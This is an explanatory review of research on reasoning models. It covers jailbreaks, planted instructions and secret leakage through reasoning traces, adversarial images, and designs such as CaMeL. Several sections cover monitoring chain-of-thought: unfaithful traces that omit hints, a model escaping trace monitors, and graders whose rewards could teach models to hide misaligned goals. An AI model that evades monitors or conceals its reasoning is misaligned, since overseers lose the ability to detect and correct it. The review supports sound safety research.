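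Ambiguity may not be the whole explanation. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used a different set of harmful requests and a different grader, and also found no clear benefit from longer reasoning. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of the requests whether it had 100 tokens for reasoning or 16,000. They too suggest ambiguity as the cause, but did not test it. Refusal rates would also stay flat if models settle most refusals before they start to reason, as Ri and colleagues found. Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating the test with requests that every reader of the policy would classify the same way. If longer reasoning still made no difference, ambiguity could not be the cause.

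### When the trace is part of the risk

Zaremba and colleagues judged only the models' final answers. OpenAI hid these models' reasoning traces from users, but developers of open-weight models can't hide theirs. Wu and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker can also read the trace.

The researchers tested 12 open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and controlled how long each one reasoned. If a model reached its limit, software ended the trace and prompted it for an answer. If the model stopped early, the software added "Wait" to keep it going. The table shows how resistance, the share of attacks that failed, changed as the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

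| What the attacker wants | Judged by the answer | Judged by the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience to a planted instruction | QwQ-32B: up from about 35% to 75% | R1-Qwen-14B: down from about 90% to under 20% |
| A secret contained in the prompt | QwQ-32B: up from about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B: down by roughly 60% |
| Help with a harmful request | Qwen3-8B: about 70% throughout | Reasoning models generally: down by 20–40% |

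Wu and colleagues call the pattern in the last column an *inverse scaling law*. They explain it with a simple model of risk. If every token has at least a probability $p$ of giving away something harmful, the chance that this happens within $L$ tokens is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

With a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 per token, the chance is about 10% over 1,000 tokens and 63% over 10,000.

In practice, the risk per token is higher where the trace discusses the secret or the harmful request, and close to zero while the model is checking a sum. Risk also differs between prompts. Suppose one prompt in ten has a risk of 1 in 1,000 per token and the other nine have none. The average risk at the start is again 1 in 10,000, but the chance of a leak is about 6% over 1,000 tokens and 10% over 10,000, and it can't go higher. In that case, a developer would gain far more by finding the dangerous prompts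 than by shortening every trace.

The inverse scaling law also follows partly from how traces are measured. A long trace contains everything in its first 1,000 tokens, so letting the same trace run longer can never reduce the harmful content in it. The more interesting questions are how fast that content builds up and how much it matters. A model that repeats a planted instruction in order to reject it may count as having failed, despite deciding correctly. Wu and colleagues accept that a planted instruction in the trace is of little practical concern if the final answer ignores it. They consider the other two cases serious. A password is no longer secret once it appears in a readable trace, and a dangerous recipe is just as usable there as in an answer.

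Hiding the trace removes much of this risk, but not all of it. Wu and colleagues describe a public competition in which participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Some models can also now call tools while reasoning. If a model makes a payment or deletes a file at that stage, the action takes effect immediately, whether or not anyone can read the trace, and a better final answer can't prevent it.

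Wu and colleagues simulated such tools by telling open-weight models that they could write calls into their traces. Phi-4-reasoning avoided every unsafe call with a limit of 100 tokens, but only about 87% with a limit of 8,000. The models had no real tools and weren't trained to use them this way, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a commercial agent. The result is still more worrying than the others, because the harmful text in the trace is itself the action. A developer can keep the benefit of longer reasoning by letting the model finish its trace before any consequential call takes effect, though this makes using tools while reasoning much less convenient.

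### Altered images and the RICH hypothesis

Images were the other weak point. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that accepts images (o1-v) on pictures with small pixel changes, which people hardly notice but which can make a model see the wrong object. They consider the result an improvement because accuracy rose with more reasoning. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, interpret the same figures differently. Attack success fell only from 46% to 39% before levelling off, far above the near-zero rates in the text tests. Accuracy on the original pictures also rose, so part of the gain may have come from better classification in general.

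The *Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis*, or RICH, is that extra reasoning protects a model more when the parts of an attacked input resemble its training data. To obey a rule such as "ignore small distortions", a model must first be able to follow instructions while looking at a distorted image. Otherwise, its reasoning has no sound basis. The acronym also fits the prediction that models with some robustness gain more from reasoning than models with none.

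To test this, McDonald and colleagues compared three related models that differ in their training on attacked images. LLaVA-v1.5 had no such training. In FARE-LLaVA-v1.5, the image encoder (the part that turns pixels into activations) was lightly trained on attacked images. Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5's training included attacked images throughout. In one experiment, the models had to name the colour, shape or texture of an object while an automated attack altered the image in small steps. The defence was an instruction to trust a written description over the image, with the description repeated up to five times. The table shows how many steps the attack needed without the defence and with the description repeated five times.

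| Model | Prior robustness | Large changes allowed | Only smaller changes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | Low | 6.2 → 7.4 | 5.7 → 7.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Medium | 6.7 → 9.2 | 18.8 → 27.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | High | 25.4 → 63.2 | No success within 100 steps |

The most robust model gained the most, as RICH predicts. The medium model gained little against large changes but much more against smaller ones, which were closer to its training. The second result is harder to explain by overall model quality alone.

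However, these models don't write long traces, and repeating a sentence in the prompt is a crude substitute for reasoning. For Delta2, stating the description once already raised the number of steps to 50.8. Repeating it four more times added 12.4, not much more than the standard error of either figure. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a robust model can use a rule, and weaker evidence that more computation helps it do so.

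In an experiment closer to real reasoning, McDonald and colleagues had five models classify the 200 altered images from the o1-v test, first directly and then after writing out their steps.

| Model | Gain from reasoning, original images | Gain from reasoning, altered images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 12.5 points | 6.5 points |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 9.5 points | 9.5 points |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 10.5 points | 11.0 points |
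| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 5.0 points | 0.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 10.5 points | 5.0 points |

Only the two models trained on attacked images kept their full gain. On 200 images, the difference between gains of 6.5 and 9.5 points could be chance, so no single row is strong evidence. The pattern across all five models is more convincing, especially since the two largest lost much of their gain, and size evidently doesn't make up for the missing training.

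A sixth model, InternVL 3.5, shows how the failure happens. It can reason for thousands of tokens, but this helped little until researchers gave its image encoder light training on attacked images. After the training, the model's reasoning trace for a picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, contained 28 mentions of the snout. Before the training, the trace contained only four, included a claim that there was no snout, and led to a wrong answer. More steps could not help because they all built on that false observation.

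McDonald and colleagues tested the hypothesis only on models that take images. For text, the hypothesis would explain why longer reasoning works well against attacks in ordinary language, and it predicts less benefit against garbled input. The evidence on that prediction is mixed. Zaremba and colleagues also tested an attack that uses inputs corresponding to no real words, which an attacker can create only with access to a model's internals. Strong versions of this attack remained effective, but more reasoning still helped in almost all tasks.

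Training on attacked images also lowers accuracy on the original ones. Without written reasoning, the two models trained this way classified about 62% of the original images correctly, compared with 69.5% for LLaVA-v1.5. McDonald and colleagues therefore recommend this training mainly for models in security applications. It also requires developers to guess which kinds of attack to train on, a problem that longer reasoning was supposed to avoid.

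### Models with reasoning switched on and off

Comparisons of whole models give mixed results. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Galinkin and Rastogi, 2025) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models across many kinds of attack. The average attack success rate was 42.5% with reasoning and 45.5% without, but the differences on some kinds of attack were much larger. Reasoning models did up to 32 points worse on one kind and 29.8 points better on another, so the average depends heavily on which attacks are included. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025) also reports that better reasoning doesn't necessarily come with better security, and OpenAI found one jailbreak test in which Claude models did better with reasoning switched off.

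The largest benefit comes from a single model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the technology company Cisco, tested 15 commercial configurations, including this model with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on reduced attack success from 34.2% to 24.0% for single prompts, and from 88.3% to 43.5% in conversations where the attacker could respond to refusals. The drop may be larger in conversations because they give the model more evidence of the user's intent, which reasoning can bring together. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, reasoning is off by default in this model, so many customers would not have the safer version.

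With roughly 460 attacks on each configuration, a 45-point drop can't be explained by chance. But Conley and Chang describe their study as comparative, not causal, and they don't report the over-refusal rate. Ri and colleagues found that reasoning often reduces either compliance with attacks or over-refusal by increasing the other, so some of Grok's improvement could come from refusing more often in general. Even with reasoning on, Grok had the third-highest attack success rate in the conversation test. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 11.2%, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest, 7.9%. The causes of these differences between models matter at least as much as Grok's reasoning setting.

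Public rankings don't isolate the effect of reasoning either. In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models and looked for *universal jailbreaks*, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) lists 448 of these for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking covers all of a developer's safeguards, which, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, include filters on inputs and outputs as well as monitors that read a model's reasoning. A model that reasons badly about attacks could therefore still rank well if a good filter protects it.

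A newer index, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published in December, at least counts both kinds of error. It combines five tests of how often 56 models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones of the same type, with more weight on the refusals. The company tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers, so a gap between the two groups may partly reflect the classifiers. For now, the index also leaves out subjects where the right response is a matter of judgement. Zaremba and colleagues found the least benefit from longer reasoning in those cases, so a high score would be weak evidence that a model handles them well.

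### Limiting what an attack can achieve

All these results concern the probability that an attack succeeds. Suppose longer reasoning cuts the success rate of planted instructions to one in 1,000. An attacker who sends 1,000 emails still has a 63% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. A developer can instead design the agent so that untrusted text cannot trigger a dangerous action, whatever the model concludes after reading it.

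*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that works this way. Suppose a pharmacist asks an agent to find a supplier's latest invoice and send the total to the accountant.

1. One model sees only the pharmacist's request. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the total and sends it to the accountant.
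2. Another model reads the invoice and returns the total. It can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
4. Before every tool call, the software checks that record against a fixed policy and blocks the call if the policy forbids it.

If the invoice contains an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, the instruction has no effect, because the model that reads it can't send email and the program has no step that sends the list. This protection doesn't depend on either model noticing the attack. However, if the invoice contains a false total, the agent will still pass it on to the accountant, because CaMeL controls where data goes but doesn't check whether the data is true.

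Agents with this design complete fewer tasks. On AgentDojo, a set of office tasks for testing agents against planted instructions, CaMeL completed 77% with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. Tasks in which the next step depends on the untrusted text are especially difficult. For example, a request to "do whatever the supplier's email asks" gives the first model nothing to plan from. Someone also has to write the policies. Policies that are too loose permit harmful calls, while overly strict ones interrupt the user so often that she may approve everything without reading it.

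Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on what an attack could cost. Let $a$ be the share of tasks in which the agent meets a planted instruction, $s$ the share of those instructions that would succeed without the design, and $D$ the damage from a success, measured in completed tasks. Giving up 7 tasks in 100 pays off when

$$a \, s \, D > 0.07$$

If one task in 1,000 contains an attack and half of the attacks would work, the restrictions are worthwhile only if a successful attack does more damage than 140 completed tasks are worth. A fraudulent payment could easily do that much damage, but a wrongly sorted newsletter would not. If longer reasoning had already cut the attack success rate $s$ to 1%, the threshold would be 7,000 tasks. An agent that can only do minor damage may therefore need nothing beyond good reasoning, but one that can move large sums still needs the restrictions.

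Later designs try to reduce the loss. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, which labels data by how trustworthy and confidential it is and uses fixed rules to decide which data may influence which actions. Fides can also hide untrusted text from the planning model until it is needed, and Costa and colleagues report that this widens the range of tasks an agent can complete securely. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes simpler designs, such as letting the agent choose only from a fixed list of actions. These suit narrow jobs, where the developer knows in advance everything the agent will need to do.

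None of these designs helps when the user is the attacker. If someone asks a chatbot how to make a poison, the request comes through the trusted channel and the answer itself is harmful, so there is no tool call to block. For such requests, developers still depend on the model's judgement and on filters that check its output.

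## What a reasoning trace shows about a model's decision

Besides filtering a model's output, a developer can have a second model, called a *monitor*, read the reasoning trace and raise an alarm before an answer reaches the user or an action takes effect. This works only if the trace reflects how the model reached its decision, which it sometimes doesn't.

### Faithful, correct and readable traces

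A trace is *faithful* to the extent that its written steps match the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses this definition and reports unfaithful traces on ordinary questions with no planted hints. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and support each answer with a different argument.

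A correct trace can still be unfaithful. Suppose a pharmacy's model has to calculate the dose for a 15 kg child, and the prompt includes an old note with the figure 150 mg. The model takes the figure from the note, then writes that 10 mg per kilogram times 15 kg is 150 mg. Every step and the dose are right, but the multiplication did not produce the answer. If the figure in the note had been 200 mg, the model might have written a calculation that led to 200 mg. A faithful trace can also be wrong, as when a model misreads the weight and multiplies the wrong number.

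*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that written reasoning seems transparent even when it diverges from the model's hidden computation. The pharmacy trace is easy to read, so a reader would have no reason to look for the note.

### Reasoning the answer needs and reasoning added afterwards

If a model can't multiply two long numbers in a single pass, it has to write down intermediate results, and the answer depends on them. In *post-hoc reasoning*, the model has settled on its answer before it starts, and the steps come after the fact. Researchers use three tests to tell these apart:

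- **Truncation.** They cut the trace short, or remove it, and make the model answer at once. If the answer stays the same, the missing text was probably not needed.
- **Editing.** They change a step so that it implies a different answer. If the answer changes too, the model was using the text.
- **Early decoding.** They train a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations before the trace is complete.

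In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) applied all three methods to five small chat models that had no special training in reasoning. The models answered four kinds of two-option question. The probe used the activations at the last token before the reasoning began. The table averages the results over the five models. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

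| Question | Accuracy gained by writing out steps | AUROC of the early probe |
|---|---|---|
| Does a statement contain an anachronism? | +1.2 points | 0.996 |
| Is a social action acceptable? | −0.2 points | 0.996 |
| Is a statement about sport plausible? | +9.4 points | 0.91 |
| Does a conclusion follow from its premises? | +9.7 points | 0.75 |

The probe did worst on logic, where written steps helped most, which suggests that the models worked out many of those answers in the text. But low probe accuracy and large gains from written steps did not always go together. Steps helped almost as much on sport, where the probe still did well. On the logic questions, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from written steps (24 points), yet its answers were also the easiest to decode early. A probe can detect a model's strong initial leaning towards an answer even when the model still needs written reasoning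 to get the remaining cases right.

Removing the trace changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. In the larger of the two exceptions, Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its correct answers on sport. Lost reasoning can't explain that many changes, because the model got only 22% of these questions wrong when the prompt told it to answer directly. The row of dots that replaced the trace probably disrupted its answers.

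On the anachronism questions, written steps barely improved accuracy, but editing the trace to be misleading reversed more than half of each model's correct answers. A model can therefore follow reasoning it doesn't need, so an edit that changes the answer doesn't prove that the original steps produced it.

Cox and colleagues also tested whether the early signal affects the answer. They added the probe's "yes" or "no" direction to the activations while the model wrote, and this reversed answers more often than a random change of the same size. In one case, the model supported its new answer by writing that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In others, it wrote true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow. But they kept adding the direction while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have affected that answer directly. The method also had little success in the one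 reasoning model they tried.

### Easy and hard questions in large reasoning models

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At successive points in each trace, they compared three predictions of the final answer: one from a probe, one from the model when forced to answer immediately, and one from a monitor that saw only the text so far.

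On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, well before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the monitor improved along the trace, where 0 means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it fell only by about half, from 0.435 to 0.227, so the clear contrast between easy and hard questions comes mainly from DeepSeek-R1.

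The gap also depends on the monitor's prompt, which told it to answer only if the text was sufficient. If a model honestly compared four options and stated its conclusion last, its trace would therefore add to the gap, even if the comparison affected the decision.

Models tended to backtrack and reconsider more when they were less certain. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or expressed a sudden realisation in 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90%, compared with 4.5% of steps in other traces. But these moments did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction, so a monitor can't assume that a written "wait" marks a change in the model's decision.

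Whether a question is easy depends on the model. In tests of DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models distilled from it, the probe could generally detect the answer to the same MMLU questions earlier in the traces of larger models. So even if today's model needs its trace to work out an answer, next year's model may settle on the answer before it writes the trace.

Safety decisions often resemble answers to the easy questions, since Ri and colleagues could predict most refusals at the first token. However, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that outcomes vary much less once the trace is fixed, so refusals are not entirely settled in advance. The two results are compatible because an outcome can be largely predictable and still depend on which trace the model writes.

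### Hints that traces leave out

Another way to test faithfulness is to plant a known influence and see whether the trace mentions it. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggested answer, to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives their main result, which is that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation may still be unfaithful.

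Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The type of training predicted the rate better than model size did. The rates also depend on how the traces are classified. In an earlier comparison, three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models therefore mean little.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint and suppress it in the answer. A simpler explanation is that answers are much shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a monitor that reads the trace gets far more information than one that reads only the answer.

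*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model computes many things in parallel, and any short explanation must omit some of them. If the pharmacy's model had used both the note and the multiplication, a trace with only the multiplication would be accurate but incomplete. But a monitor checking the trace for reliance on old notes would miss the problem whether the trace was incomplete or unfaithful.

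In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR proposes a more practical standard, which is whether the trace contains enough information for developers to monitor the model. METR views the trace as a scratchpad that helps a model with memory and planning, and its experiments suggest that the trace might meet this standard. The hint studies are a weak test of this, because a model doesn't need a scratchpad to adopt an answer that is already in the prompt.

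### When a monitor can rely on the trace

The case for monitoring traces can be set out as an argument:

1. Some harmful tasks are too hard for a model to carry out without written steps.
2. When a model carries out such a task, its trace must contain the steps it needed.
3. A monitor can understand those steps and recognise the harm in them.
4. A monitor will therefore usually detect a model carrying out such a task.

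This makes a clean trace informative on hard tasks and much less so on easy ones. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are unsafe and the monitor raises no false alarms. If the monitor catches 90% of unsafe actions, an action with a clean trace has about a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. If it catches only 10%, the chance is 0.9%, barely below the 1% the developer would have assumed without reading the trace.

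The first premise leaves out many harmful actions, such as deleting a database, which may take a single command. It also applies to fewer actions as models improve. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions that need written steps and 10% of the rest. If 20% of harmful actions need no written steps, it catches 74% overall. If better models raise that share to 60%, the same monitor catches 42%.

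The second premise holds for the steps of a calculation or a plan, but not for motives. An agent that has to write out how to schedule a series of payments may still write nothing about why it chose the recipient.

The third premise holds only if models keep reasoning in ordinary language. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model uses *looped transformers*, which run the same layers more than once before producing a token. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that models reason in a form people can't read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on keeping traces open to monitoring.

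### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI measures *monitorability*, which it defines as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest in a model's behaviour. A trace can leave out much of the model's computation and still score well. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests. Some check whether a monitor can detect the influence of a planted change, others whether it can identify the solution method, and the rest whether it can predict a property of the result, such as cheating on a coding task.

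The score, called g-mean², is based on two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

TPR is the share of real cases the monitor detects, and TNR is the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

In December 2025, OpenAI found that longer traces were easier to monitor, and that in almost every setting, reading traces worked much better than looking only at actions and answers. Monitorability changed little over two large reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI also found that developers could often replace a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model is easier to monitor and nearly as capable, but it needs more compute, which OpenAI calls a *monitorability tax*.

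Monitorability had declined by September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that under adversarial conditions, mainly when testers instruct it to, it could escape monitors that read its traces. Monitorability also fell in ordinary tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter and less informative traces, some of them empty, and says that Astra seems to have less need to write its reasoning down. The objection to the first premise predicts this change.

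Monitorability mostly recovered when Astra wrote longer traces, but not in every test. In one test involving a patient's opinion, the added cue changed Astra's answers, but the reasons in the trace looked independent of the cue, like the multiplication in the pharmacy example. Astra's trace was a worse guide to the cue's influence than Sol's in this test, although its final answers were a better guide because they cited the cue more often.

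OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the number of flags would also halve if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol and only half as much of it was detected. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's other alignment tests favour Astra too. Still, lower monitorability makes any count of detected misbehaviour harder to interpret.

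### Keeping graders from seeing the trace

If a grader marks down suspicious reasoning during reinforcement learning, the model can earn a higher reward by leaving that reasoning out of its trace and behaving as before. Developers therefore try to hide traces from the graders that set rewards, as OpenAI did in deliberative alignment.

Developers have not always kept reasoning traces hidden from the systems that score models during training. OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen some traces while it trained several models. It said it found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out subtler effects. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error at Anthropic that exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function and went unnoticed through several models.

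Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also reviewed OpenAI's evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. It judged the evidence moderately strong, since access to traces had no easily measured effect on rewards and the monitorability score stayed fairly constant. But both checks could miss a rare effect. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled 1.5% of training attempts. If 0.1% of those traces had mentioned a misaligned goal and the grader had penalised only these, it would have penalised 15 attempts in a million. Training includes so many attempts that the model might still have learned to stop mentioning the goal, and a score based on other behaviour would not have changed. Redwood Research estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training suppressed concerning statements of this kind.

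Hiding traces from graders may not be enough to keep the traces informative either. Redwood Research points out that rewarding good outputs can also change how a model writes its traces, and that new models may inherit uninformative traces when they train on older models' outputs.

This practice conflicts with defences such as RAPO and SARA, which reward the safety reasoning in the trace. A developer who relies on traces for monitoring has reason to prefer RECAP or TARS, whose rewards don't depend on the content of the trace, even if rewarding the reasoning makes traces match the answers more closely.

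### Checks that go beyond the trace

A verifier can check an agent's actions and their results without knowing why the agent chose them. This matters more as traces get shorter. Monitors that saw only actions and final outputs scored higher on Astra than on Sol, though OpenAI attributes part of the gain to quirks of individual tests. These monitors still did worse than monitors that could read the trace, so checking actions supplements reading traces rather than replacing it.

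When a trace is too short, a developer can also ask the model follow-up questions about its decision and give the monitor the new reasoning. This improved monitorability in OpenAI's preliminary experiments, especially for models that had reasoned little the first time. Most of the benefit came from the new traces rather than the answers.

Another option is to read the activations alongside the text. Boppana and colleagues found their probe reliable enough to stop DeepSeek-R1 early on MMLU, where stopping at 95% probe confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. But their probe only had to choose between four known options. To train one that detects harmful decisions, a developer would need many correctly labelled examples, and the probe might still fail on new kinds of harm. OpenAI says it is investigating activation monitoring. It also says it will not accept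 a further loss of monitorability beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it has not said what that limit is.

A probe could already help a developer decide how much weight to give a trace. If the probe confidently predicts the final decision before the first step and its prediction never changes, the steps are poor evidence of why the model decided as it did. If the prediction starts out uncertain and shifts as the model works through the facts, the developer can trust the trace more but should still check the action.

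## Predicting where reasoning will fail

A monitor can catch a bad decision only once the model is making it. A developer who could predict failures could act earlier, by testing the weak spots before release or by not using the model for some tasks. But "prediction" can mean three things, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

### Which inputs, which answers and how often

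*Class prediction* identifies a kind of input that will cause failures. For example, a developer might predict that a pharmacy's model will make more mistakes on prescriptions in unfamiliar units. McDonald and colleagues' RICH hypothesis is a class prediction, and it fitted most of their results. *Case prediction* identifies a particular answer as likely to be wrong. *Rate prediction* estimates how often failures will occur in use.

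Suppose the pharmacy's model gets 2% of ordinary prescriptions wrong and 20% of those in unfamiliar units. A prediction that it would do worse on unfamiliar units was right, but 80% of its answers there are still correct, and the pharmacist can't use the prediction to identify the wrong ones. The overall error rate also depends on how common those units are. It is 2.9% if one prescription in 20 uses them and 7.4% if six in 20 do.

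A pharmacist who knows only that 2.9% of answers are wrong has no reason to doubt one more than another. A checker that ranks answers by how doubtful they are could place every wrong answer above every right one, and the pharmacist still wouldn't know where in the list the wrong answers end. Good performance on one kind of task also may not carry over to another. In Choi and Kwon's tests, ordinary accuracy did not predict brittle safety.

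### The same wrong answer ten times, or ten different ones

Case prediction depends partly on whether a model would make the same mistake again. Suppose a developer asks two models for the same dose ten times, and the right answer is 150 mg. One model answers 200 mg every time, which is a *systematic* error. The other gives ten different answers, from 60 to 240 mg in steps of 20, so its errors are *scattered*. The *bias-variance decomposition* separates the two:

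$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and their average. The first model has a bias of 50 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 2,500. The second model's answers average 150, which is the right answer, so its error of 3,300 is all variance.

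Asking the same question twice shows that the second model is unreliable, because its answers disagree, but the first model looks reliable because it repeats its error. Averaging also helps only the second model, much as voting over paraphrases removes only errors that differ between wordings. However, a tester who has seen the first model's systematic error once can predict that it will return, whereas nobody can tell from the question which of the second model's ten scattered answers will come next.

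### How errors change with length, difficulty and size

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which type of error dominates in reasoning models. Their measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{error}(q_i)}$$

where $q_i$ is a question. It is 0 if all errors are systematic and 1 if all are scattered. For multiple-choice questions, where answers have no numerical distance, they used a version for probabilities:

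$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{CE}(y, f)\right] = D_{\text{KL}}(y \,\Vert\, \bar f) + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\bar f \,\Vert\, f)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the set of probabilities that the model gives to the options in one run, $\bar f$ is a geometric average over runs, and $y$ puts all the probability on the correct option. The cross-entropy, CE, is the total error. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so the first term on the right-hand side is the bias and the second is the variance.

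The tests were run in summer 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They covered science and general knowledge questions (GPQA and MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench), and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objectives. Each model generally attempted every question at least 30 times.

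When Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by the average length of the reasoning, errors were more scattered on the questions with longer traces. That could reflect difficulty, since models write more about hard questions. The researchers also compared runs on the same question, split at the median length. The longer runs had clearly more scattered errors, although accuracy was about the same. Length may not be the cause, because a model can keep writing after its reasoning has gone wrong. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

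Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but the effect of size on the kind of error depended on difficulty. On easy MMLU questions, the larger models' remaining errors were more systematic than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, they were at least as scattered, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, tiny transformers learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these transformers got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. In a blog post about the work, Hägele and colleagues call the overall relationship between intelligence and incoherence "inconsistent" and describe the result for long tasks as their most robust.

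The measure can also behave oddly. Suppose an agent's code passes a software test with probability $p$. On the scale used for SWE-bench, its error is $1-p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so its error-incoherence is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

On a single test, an agent that fails less often always scores as more incoherent. An agent that fails one time in 100 has an incoherence score of 0.99, while one that fails 99 times in 100 scores 0.01. This can't explain why incoherence generally rose with the number of actions on SWE-bench, because total error rose too. But o3-mini completed more tasks when it took more actions, and it also had the steepest rise in incoherence, so part of its rise may come from how the score is calculated.

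### Whether scattered errors are evidence about misalignment

Hägele and colleagues see their results as evidence that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* disputes this, pointing out that a model with very low variance and even lower bias counts as highly incoherent, although it almost never fails. Such a model could still pursue a harmful goal competently.

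The essay also objects that bias can come from a lack of ability. A small transformer that keeps missing the lowest point has no rival goal, so it is hardly evidence about goals that larger transformers' misses are less consistent. The study also doesn't rule out a model that hides a harmful aim. If the model behaved well under test, researchers would see only its unintended mistakes, which might well be scattered. A commenter on the essay adds that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random, so even a perfect player could look incoherent.

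Replying in the same discussion, the research team agrees that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency between repeated runs, and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. Another commenter defends a weaker inference, that scattered failures slightly suggest a model is not a very capable system with the wrong goal. The commenter reasons that such a system should know the best way to pursue its goal and so fail the same way each time, but thinks "extremely weak evidence" would be a fair description. The study accepts that bias could come to dominate if training rewarded the wrong thing.

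These objections don't undermine the finding about long tasks, which has a practical consequence for safety tests. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every run. Hägele and colleagues chose this example for its high variance, but a test with a single run would have recorded whichever answer came up.

### Comparing a task's demands with a model's abilities

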